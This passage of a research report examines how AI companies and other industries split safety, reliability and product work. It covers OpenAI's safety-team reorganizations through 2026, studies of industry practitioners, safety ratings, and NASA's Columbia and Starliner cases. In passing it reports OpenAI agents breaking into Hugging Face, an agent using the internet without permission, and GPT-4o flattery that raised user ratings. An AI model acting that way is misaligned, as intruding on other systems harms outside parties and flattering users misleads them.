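None of these companies had exactly the same split between safety, reliability and value teams as an AI company. GM comes closest, because the category that staff chose for a complaint determined how seriously the company took it. Uber faced a trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards that also arises in AI monitoring. Cruise is the weakest case for blaming separate teams, because its leaders had the main facts within hours.

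| Case | Form of aggregation failure | Nobody measured the risk | Leaders knew and accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Combined effect | Fits well for the total risk, which nobody assessed | Fits partly, since managers chose each change and knew about phone use |
| Cruise | Misclassified warning overnight, then warning without authority | Fits poorly, since engineers had worked out the dragging by morning | Fits well for the press statements and the decision to keep driving, but is disputed for the regulators |
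| General Motors | Misclassified warning | Fits poorly, since GM had tests, complaints and injury claims | Plausible for the stalling, with less support for the airbag link |
| Boeing | Combined effect | Fits partly, since nobody evaluated MCAS as a whole | Unsettled for senior leaders, though two pilots deceived the FAA |

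## The record of safety-team reorganizations

After its fatal crash, Uber set up a safety department separate from the teams that built and tested its cars. OpenAI did the opposite in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under the same executive as research, after three years of creating, closing and rearranging groups with safety duties. This history is good evidence of which groups were responsible for which risks. It is much weaker evidence that the changes caused anyone to miss a danger, although critics often cite it as proof of neglect.

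### Where the work and the authority went at OpenAI

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had three main safety teams. Safety Systems dealt with products already in use, Preparedness with severe dangers from the newest models, and Superalignment with future systems smarter than people.

| Date | Change | Where the work went | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Three teams share safety work | Each team had its own area | Preparedness made recommendations, and an advisory body was to inform decisions |
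| May 2024 | Superalignment ends | Co-founder John Schulman took over its leader's duties | No known veto moved, but a new board committee began advising on critical safety decisions |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness ends | Economists went to the chief economist, other staff to various teams | No known veto moved, since the team's leader advised executives and the board |
| April 2025 (reported) | Safety governance moves to the Safety Advisory Group | Several teams shared the work of Preparedness | The group judged which protections a model needed, with the board committee above it |
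| February 2026 | Mission Alignment ends | Six or seven staff took other roles | No known veto moved |
| July 2026 | Safety and research merge | Safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, vice president of research and safety | OpenAI promised safety staff a more direct role in launches but named nobody with a veto |
| End of July 2026 (disputed) | Preparedness reportedly breaks up | Senior staff in existing teams took biological and cyber risks | OpenAI named a head of safety but not who decides |

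The Preparedness team came closest to bringing everyone's evidence together. Its first head, Aleksander Madry, said in a statement on Senator Chuck Schumer's website that the team would test for, monitor and forecast risks, then combine its findings in regular reports with recommendations. Those reports would provide the joint view that the pharmacy chatbot's three teams lacked, but making recommendations would not in itself give Preparedness a veto.

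The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to the Superalignment team when the team began. The newsletter Obsolete cites a Fortune report that the team never got the computing power it was promised. When the team's leaders left, Schulman took over the duties of one of them, Jan Leike, according to a Verge article that TechYes reposted. Schulman moved to Anthropic three months later.

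OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised on how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most valuable work. The team's leader, Miles Brundage, wrote in a farewell message published by The Obsolete Newsletter that some projects would move to the new Mission Alignment team. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment sixteen months later, so any project still there needed a third team. An unresolved concern can lose its owner at each handover, but nobody has published an example of this happening.

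OpenAI's Mission Alignment team may not belong on a list of closed safety teams. In *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, Ropek (2026) quotes OpenAI describing the team as helping to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". But according to Data Phoenix, when OpenAI closed the team, it called it "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission. Çıtak (2026) reports that a spokesperson said the staff would do similar work in their new roles. If the "support function" description is accurate, the closure probably removed little or no safety testing.

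The 2025 change drew less attention but matters more for how authority is divided. A spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had put "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, a staff committee whose leaders serve one-year terms, while several teams handled capabilities, evaluations and protections. The advisory group would therefore judge evidence that other teams produced, an arrangement that works best if the group sees more than those teams' summaries.

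A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures under the earlier arrangement were "very siloed". The employee said, "I could never really tell what we had promised", and also couldn't tell who was working on it or whether anyone had finished. This is one anonymous person's recollection, but it suggests that the safety organization had silos within it, much like those between safety, reliability and product teams.

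Formal power to stop a release seems to have stayed above the closed teams, none of which is known to have had it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, describes the board's Safety and Security Committee as "supposedly" able to halt releases. Closing the teams may still have mattered, because the committee can't act on warnings that don't reach it. The committee has also lost expertise. Of the five technical staff among its first members in May 2024, only two still held the same or similar jobs eleven months later.

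### The Preparedness dispute

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, shortly after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and added that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

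The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that the two sides agree that senior staff within existing teams had taken responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The Financial Times hadn't withdrawn its report when OpenAI denied it. The Next Web also admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing its article. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologized for inaccurate information and wrote that, as it understood the matter, the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. Scandinaro had joined from Anthropic in February and moved to work on AI that improves itself.

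The disagreement may be partly about what "team" means. If specialists sit in different groups but share a manager, OpenAI could still call them a team, while a reporter could say the team was broken up. For catching risks, it matters more whether somebody still combines their findings, as Madry said Preparedness would. A model might score just below the danger thresholds for both hacking and improving other AI systems. Each specialist could reasonably pass it, but the two abilities together might justify a pause. Jain is the obvious person to make that judgment, but would have to do so alongside all the other duties of a head of safety.

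Sharing preparedness work among several teams wasn't entirely new. OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared this work, after the previous head of preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the role. Fortune (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was recruiting a new head. The change in the summer of 2026 may therefore have been more a return to the earlier structure than the sudden end of a long-established one.

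OpenAI continued to use the thresholds Preparedness had maintained. On the day of its denial, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Around the start of October, OpenAI shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests. Someone could evidently still stop a release, which counts against the idea that the reorganization removed all restraint. But the decision may have relied on tests and habits the old team had built.

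### Changes at other companies

Google, Microsoft and Meta had already moved or closed comparable teams.

- Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply its principles for responsible AI, as Platformer reported in March 2023. It kept a central office that sets the rules.
- Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information, and sent most of the staff to its generative AI product group.
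- Google moved its Responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind in April 2024. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this would bring them closer to where the company builds its models.

Microsoft lost some of the people who worked alongside designers and kept the central staff who set the rules, while Meta and Google moved specialists closer to the teams that build products. These changes are more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to who can stop a release at those companies today.

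At Anthropic, the closest recent event to a reorganization was the resignation in February 2026 of Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards against misuse. Sharma left with a letter about "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). A resignation doesn't by itself move work or authority between teams, though it can be a warning about a company's priorities.

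### Safety staff inside research or apart from it

OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, explained the July merger in a memo seen by WIRED's Maxwell Zeff. He wrote that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that the time between releases had fallen sharply. As a result, he wrote, it had "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a statement to WIRED, Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

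Timing is a good argument for placing safety researchers with the training team. If a company takes twelve weeks to prepare a release, a three-week safety review at the end leaves some room to change the model. With a four-week cycle, the same review either takes up most of the schedule or comes too late to affect the training. A safety researcher who sits with the training team could object to a new reward before anyone uses it. OpenAI's researchers on emotional reliance were not in that position when the company added user ratings to GPT-4o's training.

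Embedded staff also know things that a separate reviewer would have to ask about. Deciding whether to restart the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in required knowing what the model had learned in training. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings that nobody acts on. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the changes would bring "deeper integration" of research, safety, security and model development, according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

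Semafor argues that "safety is the product", because OpenAI can't survive for long by selling unreliable systems. That is probably true of faults that customers notice and dislike, but the argument is much less reassuring about flattery, which raised GPT-4o's scores with users.

Critics of the merger argue that safety staff who report within research are less independent and have less leverage to delay a product. They may depend on a research manager for promotion, staff and computing time, and the economists' job-design result suggests that people will neglect hard-to-measure safety work when they also have well-measured research goals. A separate team can also look across products, whereas someone assigned to one model may never learn that another group has seen the same odd behavior.

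If safety and research have separate heads, a dispute over a launch can reach the chief executive as two opposing recommendations. If one vice president runs both, that person may settle the dispute first and send up a single recommendation. The decision may be better informed, especially as Glaese was already OpenAI's head of alignment. But the people above her may never learn of the objection, and an investigator would later struggle to tell whether they had overlooked the risk or accepted it.

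Jan Leike's experience at OpenAI is a reason not to expect too much from a separate safety team. When he left in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities, according to Fortune (2024). The Superalignment team he co-led was about as prominent as a separate team can be, with its own name, a public promise of resources and a co-founder of the company as its other leader. If it didn't get the promised computing power, its independence gave it little control over what OpenAI did.

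A company could seat safety specialists with researchers and still let someone outside research set the specialists' pay, hear their objections and stop a launch. OpenAI's public explanations cover in some detail where the specialists sit and whom they report to, but not who can overrule Glaese or whether an embedded specialist can bypass her.

### David Robinson's objection

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 after three and a half years. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an Atlantic essay published on October 3, he argued that OpenAI's culture was broken.

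Robinson's complaint was mainly about pace. He wrote that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", finding problems and improving its protections in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his claim that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which he said grow as the models become more capable. He didn't accuse his colleagues of carelessness or bad faith. He wrote that they "try to make good choices", but that the company sprints from one launch to the next and takes less care than he thinks it needs.

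A former OpenAI employee wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). He also argues that new rules and laws won't be enough.

According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving live monitoring, and making sure that its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. Only the last of these answers a complaint about pace, and the cancelled Astra launch that same week gives it some support.

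If Robinson is right, moving safety staff between departments would achieve little on its own. A company that releases products and fixes them afterward has accepted that some faults will reach users, which is closer to knowingly taking a risk than to failing to combine evidence. Taking that risk may be reasonable for faults the company can reverse, such as GPT-4o's flattery, though some users may already have been harmed. It makes much less sense for agents that can break into another company.

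However, his call for redundancy is relevant to the merger. If the same executive sets the research schedule and controls the safety review, that person's optimism about a launch could weaken both.

Robinson's essay is an argument informed by his work close to the launches, but it doesn't count missed risks or compare OpenAI's organizational structures. He may also have left partly because he wanted more caution than most of his colleagues did, though that wouldn't make him wrong.

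### Too many changes at once

It would be hard to tell whether OpenAI's 2026 reorganization affected how many risks the company catches, because so much else changed around the same time. The company was preparing for a stock market listing, releasing models faster and responding to the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists departures including the heads of safety systems and ethics, the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had chaired the Safety Advisory Group in 2025, also left in July.

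The earlier changes have the same problem. When OpenAI moved governance to the Safety Advisory Group, the Financial Times was reporting that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI called that description unfair. Testing time could easily matter more than which committee reviews the results.

The reasons for the departures are ambiguous. One source told Axios that the 2026 exits were an overdue removal of weak leaders, while another person told the Financial Times of "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among staff. Brockman argues that OpenAI's departures only seem unusual because of the attention they get, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. Gizmodo, in an otherwise mocking article about OpenAI's turnover of safety leaders, acknowledges that there's no direct evidence that the head of safety systems left because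 the company was cutting back safety procedures to release products faster.

Former employees can explain their own reasons for leaving better than other people's. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's AGI safety staff had left within months. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher there, suspected that the others who left shared his doubts about the company's readiness, but he couldn't speak for all of them. Brundage gave restrictions on publishing as one reason for leaving, but praised OpenAI's growing investment in safety culture.

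OpenAI mishandled the warnings of May and June while it still had a head of preparedness and a separately managed safety organization, so the later merger can't explain the Hugging Face break-in. This doesn't show that the merger was right, because the problem may only have been that nobody had made Preparedness responsible for monitoring research systems.

A simple comparison of the years before and after teams merged would mislead even if nothing else changed. Companies often reorganize after an especially bad period, and the next period will probably look better by chance. A rise in disclosed incidents can mean that a company is having more of them or that it has started looking for them.

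### What would allow a test

No AI company publishes how often it missed a risk before and after a reorganization. To calculate that rate, researchers would need a list of all serious risks the company or outsiders found, including those staff caught in time. For each risk, they would need to know when any team first had evidence of it, who received that evidence, who could have stopped the activity and what that person decided. They would also need to know the number of releases and exactly how reporting lines, pay and authority changed.

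The missed-risk rate would be the share of releases with a serious risk that some team had evidence of beforehand but the company failed to address. Cases where leaders considered the evidence and accepted the risk should be counted separately, because those were deliberate choices rather than failures to combine what the teams knew. Counting written objections instead wouldn't work, because embedding safety staff in other teams could reduce objections either when researchers fix problems in conversation or when safety staff stop objecting.

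Serious failures are also so rare that a company can't quickly tell whether merging its teams reduced them. Suppose a company makes 20 major releases a year, and its missed-risk rate falls from 10% to 5% after it merges the teams. It would expect two missed risks in the year before the merger and one in the year after. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual threshold for statistical significance, it would need about 430 releases both before and after the merger, which would take more than 20 years each.

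An independent group could get an answer sooner by planting harmless test problems whose clues are split between teams, then recording whether anyone put the clues together and whether the warning reached someone who could act. About 80 planted problems in each period would be enough to detect a rise in the share caught from 60% to 80%. Staff must not know which problems are planted. The tests would cover only the kinds of failure their designers had imagined.

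A company could also reorganize some product groups before others. Suppose missed warnings fall from ten to four in the groups reorganized first, and from ten to seven in the rest over the same months. If both sets of groups would have changed by the same amount without the reorganization, it prevented about three missed warnings, not six. That assumption is much more plausible if the company chooses the first groups at random than if it lets managers volunteer.

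## Interviews and surveys about responsibility and safety culture

Researchers have asked AI practitioners whether they know who should deal with a problem and whether anyone listens when they raise one, which an organization chart doesn't show. The answers describe day-to-day work, but they can't establish how often divided responsibility causes harm.

### Silos in recent industry interviews

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people in Ireland and the UK, in jobs ranging from data analysis and cybersecurity to customer support. Ten described departments that worked in isolation from each other, ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and eight raised both problems. Compliance staff were often cut off from the people who ran the systems, and some departments saw compliance as paperwork that another department should do.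 Technical staff talked about weaknesses in the systems, while marketing and business staff tended to leave accountability to compliance staff or an outside supplier.

The researchers found these 15 people through their own professional networks, so ten out of 15 isn't a reliable estimate of the share of companies that have silos. Even a random sample of that size would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 38% to 88%.

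The interviews also contain support for both rival explanations. Six people reported a lack of systematic testing for bias, so some risks may have gone unmeasured. A senior data analyst, however, said that senior leaders saw several options that traded profit against bias and chose according to their financial targets. Those leaders already had the evidence, so putting the analysts and compliance staff in one team wouldn't have told them anything new.

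*AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) describes interviews that began with a deliberately broad question about "AI safety". The developers answered with specific technical failures in their own systems. In the follow-up survey, the researchers described concrete failures rather than leaving respondents to interpret the phrase. A company that asks its staff whether "safety" is a priority may likewise get answers about several different things.

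Sharing responsibility more widely won't necessarily help. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that when several roles, teams or levels of management share responsibility, nobody may be held accountable for a bad outcome. Srivastava and Sah's plan for shared ownership of measurement would avoid this only if each department had a specific share of the responsibility.

### Responsibility for one component

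For a 2023 paper, Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers about AI systems built from separate components and services. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarizes their finding that people take responsibility for the parts they directly control and may ignore harms elsewhere in the chain. Modular design encourages this, since modules are useful partly because other people don't need to know how they work inside.

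*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organization at the end of such a chain may not know about a risk:

- a supplier knows but doesn't pass it on, probably for commercial reasons,
- the supplier doesn't know that it created the risk, or
- the risk appears only when the components work together.

Better communication would deal with the first and might help with the third, but the second needs a new test. Teams inside one company have less commercial reason to keep secrets from each other, but they can still fail in all three ways.

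*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers who wanted to prevent harm still placed the main responsibility on users. However, one developer of healthcare AI felt directly responsible for some users' well-being. That is only one person, but it suggests that people may feel more responsible when they can picture who would get hurt.

### Ethics staff who have to persuade

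*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly held in late 2019, about their work on fairness and accountability in AI. More than half did this work alone, and 11 did it as volunteers on top of their official jobs. One said that colleagues responded to a new issue with "Whose job is this?" Most had trouble showing what their work achieved, because their companies measured things like clicks, new users and revenue. Some considered misleading metrics a bigger threat than having no metrics.

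In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) explain how a concern can stall even when nobody opposes it. They interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Product teams were generally friendly, but product managers controlled the time and money, and the ethics staff couldn't require a change. They had to find out who had influence on a team, win that person over, and borrow engineers' time without asking too often. Success depended on personal relationships, which a reorganization could undo, and one intern had three bosses in three months.

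Some ethics staff avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product. This is sensible for staff without authority, but it turns a safety concern into a value concern, which the product team may weigh like any other improvement that could wait until after launch. At General Motors, staff who called a stalling engine a matter of "customer convenience" gave it less attention.

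They also faced a high burden of proof. The same intern's team had to show that slowing the spread of harmful material would save the company more money than it cost. He never saw strong enough evidence, so the company continued to favor engagement. Product metric owners don't have to meet that standard, because a launch goes ahead unless somebody proves that it shouldn't.

Managers may give a very different account. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed the fairness team and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics had publicly criticized the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. A survey of only directors like him might have found no problem.

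Ali and colleagues also cite a survey in which 80% of people who audit algorithms said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. The figure could be this high even if companies implemented most recommendations. An auditor who makes ten recommendations, each with a 15% chance of being ignored, has about an 80% chance of having at least one ignored. To judge how serious the problem is, researchers would need to know which recommendations companies ignored and what happened next.

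At a conference workshop that Rakova and colleagues ran, several groups wanted employees, committees and board members to be able to veto an AI system, whatever the other considerations. People who could otherwise only warn about a system could then stop it. But the participants were a highly self-selected group with an interest in responsible AI, and their proposal isn't evidence that such a veto works.

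### A model handed over without its limits

Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021) interviewed 45 people at 28 organizations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, a study of the handover between the people who train models and those who build products. Model teams usually received an accuracy target and perhaps some rules about data security and privacy. Only two interviewees on model teams reported receiving a fairness requirement.

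Model teams would test a model's accuracy and hand it over, and many of their members thought their responsibility ended there. Several product teams had no plan for testing the finished product and tested it informally or not at all. Only 11 of the 28 organizations collected data on how their systems performed in use, and the model teams couldn't always see that data. The word "performance" also caused trouble, because data scientists used it to mean accuracy while many software engineers took it to mean response time.

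A hypothetical example shows how a model's limits can be lost in a handover. Suppose a model reads typed prescriptions with 98% accuracy and handwritten ones with 70%. If 5% of the test prescriptions are handwritten, its overall accuracy is 96.6%. The product team asked for at least 95%, so the model passes, and the handover document gives only the overall figure. The product team then sells the system to a clinic where half the prescriptions are handwritten, and accuracy there is 84%.

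If the model team had measured the two kinds of input separately, this would be an aggregation failure, because the model team knew about the weakness and the other team knew about the clinic. If it had recorded only the overall figure, nobody would have measured the risk. Nahar and colleagues suggest recording each team's expectations in more formal documents, such as model cards. Those documents would have to include results for each kind of input, because the overall figure of 96.6% was accurate but didn't show the weakness.

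### Who agrees to talk

These studies reached quite different people, and each left out some who would have been useful.

| Study | Interviews | How researchers found people | Who was missing or scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCormack and colleagues | 15 | Their own professional networks | Machine-learning engineers |
| Ali and colleagues | 25 | Direct messages and referrals | People who refused, many because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice |
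| Rakova and colleagues | 26 | Contacts and referrals | People with purely research roles |
| Nahar and colleagues | 45 | Networks, events, LinkedIn and referrals | Managers and staff of large technology companies |

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Refusals on that scale could bias the results in either direction. If 30% of the people contacted had seen a company ignore a warning, and they were twice as likely as the rest to agree to an interview, they would make up 46% of the interviewees. If confidentiality agreements instead made them half as likely as the rest to agree, they would make up 18%.

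Staff at the leading AI labs are particularly hard to study. The companies in Ali's sample had at least 6,000 employees, far more than OpenAI or Anthropic had at the time. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) drew on 93 survey responses and 17 interviews, but was open to anyone who considered their work relevant to AI safety or ethics, including independent researchers. The New York Times' interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees reveal more about one lab than any of these studies, but the reporters were investigating a known failure, so they did not seek a representative sample. Resignation statements are even more selective, since they come only from people who left and chose to speak.

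### Measuring safety culture with a questionnaire

Factories, building sites and hospitals have long surveyed their staff about safety. These surveys measure safety climate, which is employees' shared view of how much safety really matters at work. Safety climate is the part of safety culture that is easiest to measure with a questionnaire.

One widely used survey is the Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire, which Kines and colleagues published in 2011. Employees rate their agreement with 50 statements on a four-point scale. The statements cover seven topics, including whether managers put safety first and treat people fairly after an accident, whether coworkers accept risks, and whether staff trust the safety system. Researchers average the answers for each topic and compare the averages across groups or sites.

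An accident can lower a site's score on a safety culture survey, so finding more injuries at low-scoring sites doesn't by itself show that low scores predict injuries. Suppose two sites are equally safe, but one has a serious accident by bad luck. If workers at both sites fill in the questionnaire a month later, those at the unlucky site will probably rate their managers lower, and their site will wrongly seem to have been the more dangerous one before the accident.

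*Safety Climate and Injuries*, a 2010 meta-analysis by Beus, Payne, Bergman and Arthur, separated studies that related safety climate to later injuries from those that related it to earlier ones. Safety climate predicted later injuries, but earlier injuries predicted an organization's climate score better. The predictions also weakened when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. Of the safety climate topics, employees' view of management's commitment to safety predicted injuries most reliably. A poor score therefore deserves attention, but one collected after a disaster is weak evidence that bad culture caused the disaster. The same caution applies to the interviews that outside investigators held after the Uber and Boeing crashes.

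An AI company couldn't use a factory safety survey unchanged. Factory workers answer questions about dangers to themselves and the people beside them, while the people an AI system harms are usually strangers to the company's staff. Serious AI incidents are also too rare for one company to check whether its survey scores predict them. It could instead compare each group's scores with its record on smaller events, such as how many planted test problems it caught.

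A survey of psychological safety, or whether people feel they can speak up without being punished or embarrassed, wouldn't replace questions about responsibility. *Safety First* (2026) uses an 11-item version with statements such as "I feel safe offering new ideas, even if they aren't fully-formed ideas." Someone could agree with that and still work for a manager who ignores warnings. In the research on open secrets, people who felt safe speaking up were still less likely to do so when they thought others knew about the problem.

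*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that Anthropic published results from an internal survey about whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and it names low response rates and survey fatigue as the main difficulties. A company could use the same method to ask about specific events, such as whether an employee raised a concern about a model in the past three months and was told the outcome. Comparing answers across safety, reliability and product teams might show where concerns go unanswered. But staff might not answer honestly if their managers could identify them.

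### What outside ratings measure

Outsiders need an AI company's permission to survey its staff, so they mostly rate what the company publishes. The best-known rating comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. For the latest edition, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the institute collected evidence on nine companies, and seven outside experts used it to grade them. On governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−, while the other four companies failed.

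That grade rests on four indicators. One is the company's legal structure and mandate. The other three are how open the company is about its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees can report concerns safely. These matter when someone has a warning and management won't listen. They provide little information about whether a log from the reliability team reaches the safety team, so a company could get an A and still have the pharmacy chatbot's problem.

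A separate part of the index covers published safety frameworks and is more relevant to decision rights. The reviewers objected that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute also says it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of executives. These findings are useful for understanding formal authority, but a company with a clear veto on paper may never use it.

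Ratings based on written commitments can reward companies for good writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies, and eight got 10% or less for risk culture. xAI got 50%, partly because its framework said it might survey employees about future developments in AI. Seven months later, the index's reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The two ratings measured different things, but a reader who saw only the first would have thought much better of the company.

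Whistleblowing policies have the same weakness. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gives a policy points for stating that confidentiality agreements can't prevent reports about safety. That wording is valuable, but employees also need to believe that the company will honor it. In the 2026 index, reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, for example, but the company had enforced a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts criticism of the company.

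The index tries to look beyond companies' policies by using news reports and a 35-question survey. Only five of the nine companies responded, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims and may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure. Some reviewers noted that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported cases of retaliation against whistleblowers, but that could mean that nobody had retaliated, nobody had spoken up or no journalist had looked.

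The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, about a week after an OpenAI team saw an agent using the internet without permission. OpenAI's C+ was the top grade for risk assessment in that edition. The reviewers couldn't have known about the agent because OpenAI hadn't disclosed the incident. A rater would need a company's internal records of who received such a warning, when, and what they did to judge how the company handled it.

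## Coordinating structures tested in other fields

A coordinating structure is any role, committee, rule or shared measure meant to combine the information and authority of several teams. AI companies have had little time to test theirs, but space agencies, navies, hospitals and software operators have been testing theirs for much longer. Some of these structures give someone the power to stop work, while others only make sure people share what they know.

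### How foam strikes became routine at NASA

On February 1, 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

NASA's original design rules required that the space shuttle's fuel tank shed no debris, and engineers built the heat shield to withstand only the lightest impacts. But debris damaged Columbia so badly on its first flight, in 1981, that NASA had to replace more than 300 tiles in the shield. Over the life of the program, shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles per flight. After enough safe landings, staff came to see strikes by foam from the tank as a maintenance job between flights instead of a danger to the crew.

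Some of the largest pieces of foam came from the bipod ramp, which surrounded a strut that attached the shuttle to the tank. When a ramp lost foam in 1983, NASA recorded an "In-Flight Anomaly", a label that required staff to resolve the problem or prove it harmless before the next launch. They closed the anomaly after repairing the tiles, without fixing the foam. After another loss in 1992, the office responsible for the shuttle as a whole called the damage an "accepted flight risk", while the fuel tank's project office decided that it wasn't a safety issue. The offices reached different conclusions about whether there was a danger, but either conclusion allowed the next launch to go ahead.

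In October 2002, ramp foam hit one of the shuttle's booster rockets. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording another anomaly, but managers gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and let the deadline slip until after the next two flights, the second of which was Columbia's last. Program rules didn't require a launch review to discuss an unfinished action, and the October strike doesn't appear in the documents from Columbia's review.

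NASA's headquarters safety office had also estimated a 99% chance that the next flight would not lose foam from the same area. The office left out three known losses and assumed that a second ramp, which had never been seen to shed foam, was just as likely to shed it. The accident investigators later counted seven losses, including Columbia's, in 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. The chance of at least one loss in two flights is 2% if the rate is 1% per flight, and 19% if it is 10%.

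The foam loss before the Columbia accident was a misclassified warning, much like General Motors' stalling engines. Three months before the accident, managers formally accepted the foam as a risk without any engineering analysis of the latest loss. They also had a deadline for the next section of the International Space Station. Once Columbia was in orbit, engineers who worried about the strike couldn't change their managers' belief that foam was harmless, so the case also became a warning without authority.

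### An engineering authority outside the program

NASA already had safety staff, and it told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that this wasn't true in practice and that safety staff had often accepted critical risks without evidence to support the decision.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, whose powers Spaceflight Now lists. The authority would

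- decide what counted as an anomaly,
- analyze hazards across the whole shuttle,
- be the only body that could waive a technical standard, and
- independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

NASA headquarters, not the shuttle program, would fund the independent technical authority that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended. Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

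The power to classify problems may matter as much as the power to stop a launch. In October 2002, the people who classified the foam strike as an "action" rather than an anomaly also had a launch schedule to keep. The board's plan would have given that decision to someone with no schedule to keep, and calling the strike an anomaly would have forced the program to deal with it before flying again.

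NASA set up technical authorities but didn't keep them fully separate from the programs they oversaw. A critique of the effort to resume shuttle flights, published by SpaceRef, argued that NASA had committed to an early launch date that drove many of its decisions. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017), a report from the US government's auditors, found that officials with technical authority over engineering and safety also held jobs in the programs they oversaw, which exposed them to pressure over costs and schedules. The board had warned about that tension 14 years earlier. NASA argued that the dual roles had worked well, but it separated them for engineering in 2018 and for safety in 2019.

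A more recent case suggests that formal separation isn't enough. In June 2024, NASA launched two astronauts on a test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, and five thrusters failed as it approached the space station. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier test flights. An investigation released in February 2026, described in The Space Review's *We failed them*, found that NASA had accepted the thruster risk without resolving its cause. Some staff felt that they had to prove the capsule unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. The program was also often under deadline pressure, spending 41 months of the five years before the flight within six months of a planned launch. NASA acknowledged that its goal of having two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions.

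Classification also caused trouble at NASA. A member of the agency's safety advisory panel argued that if NASA had declared a mishap or close call soon after docking, it would have been much clearer who would decide how to bring the crew home. According to NASA, the panel's 2025 annual report still lists technical authority among the factors behind the agency's biggest challenges.

NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty and the astronauts home on another spacecraft. The public accounts don't establish whether NASA's technical authorities were responsible for that decision, so the flight is weak evidence about how useful those authorities are. It's better evidence that a program's goals can affect safety decisions even when technical authorities exist.

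### The Navy's submarine safety program

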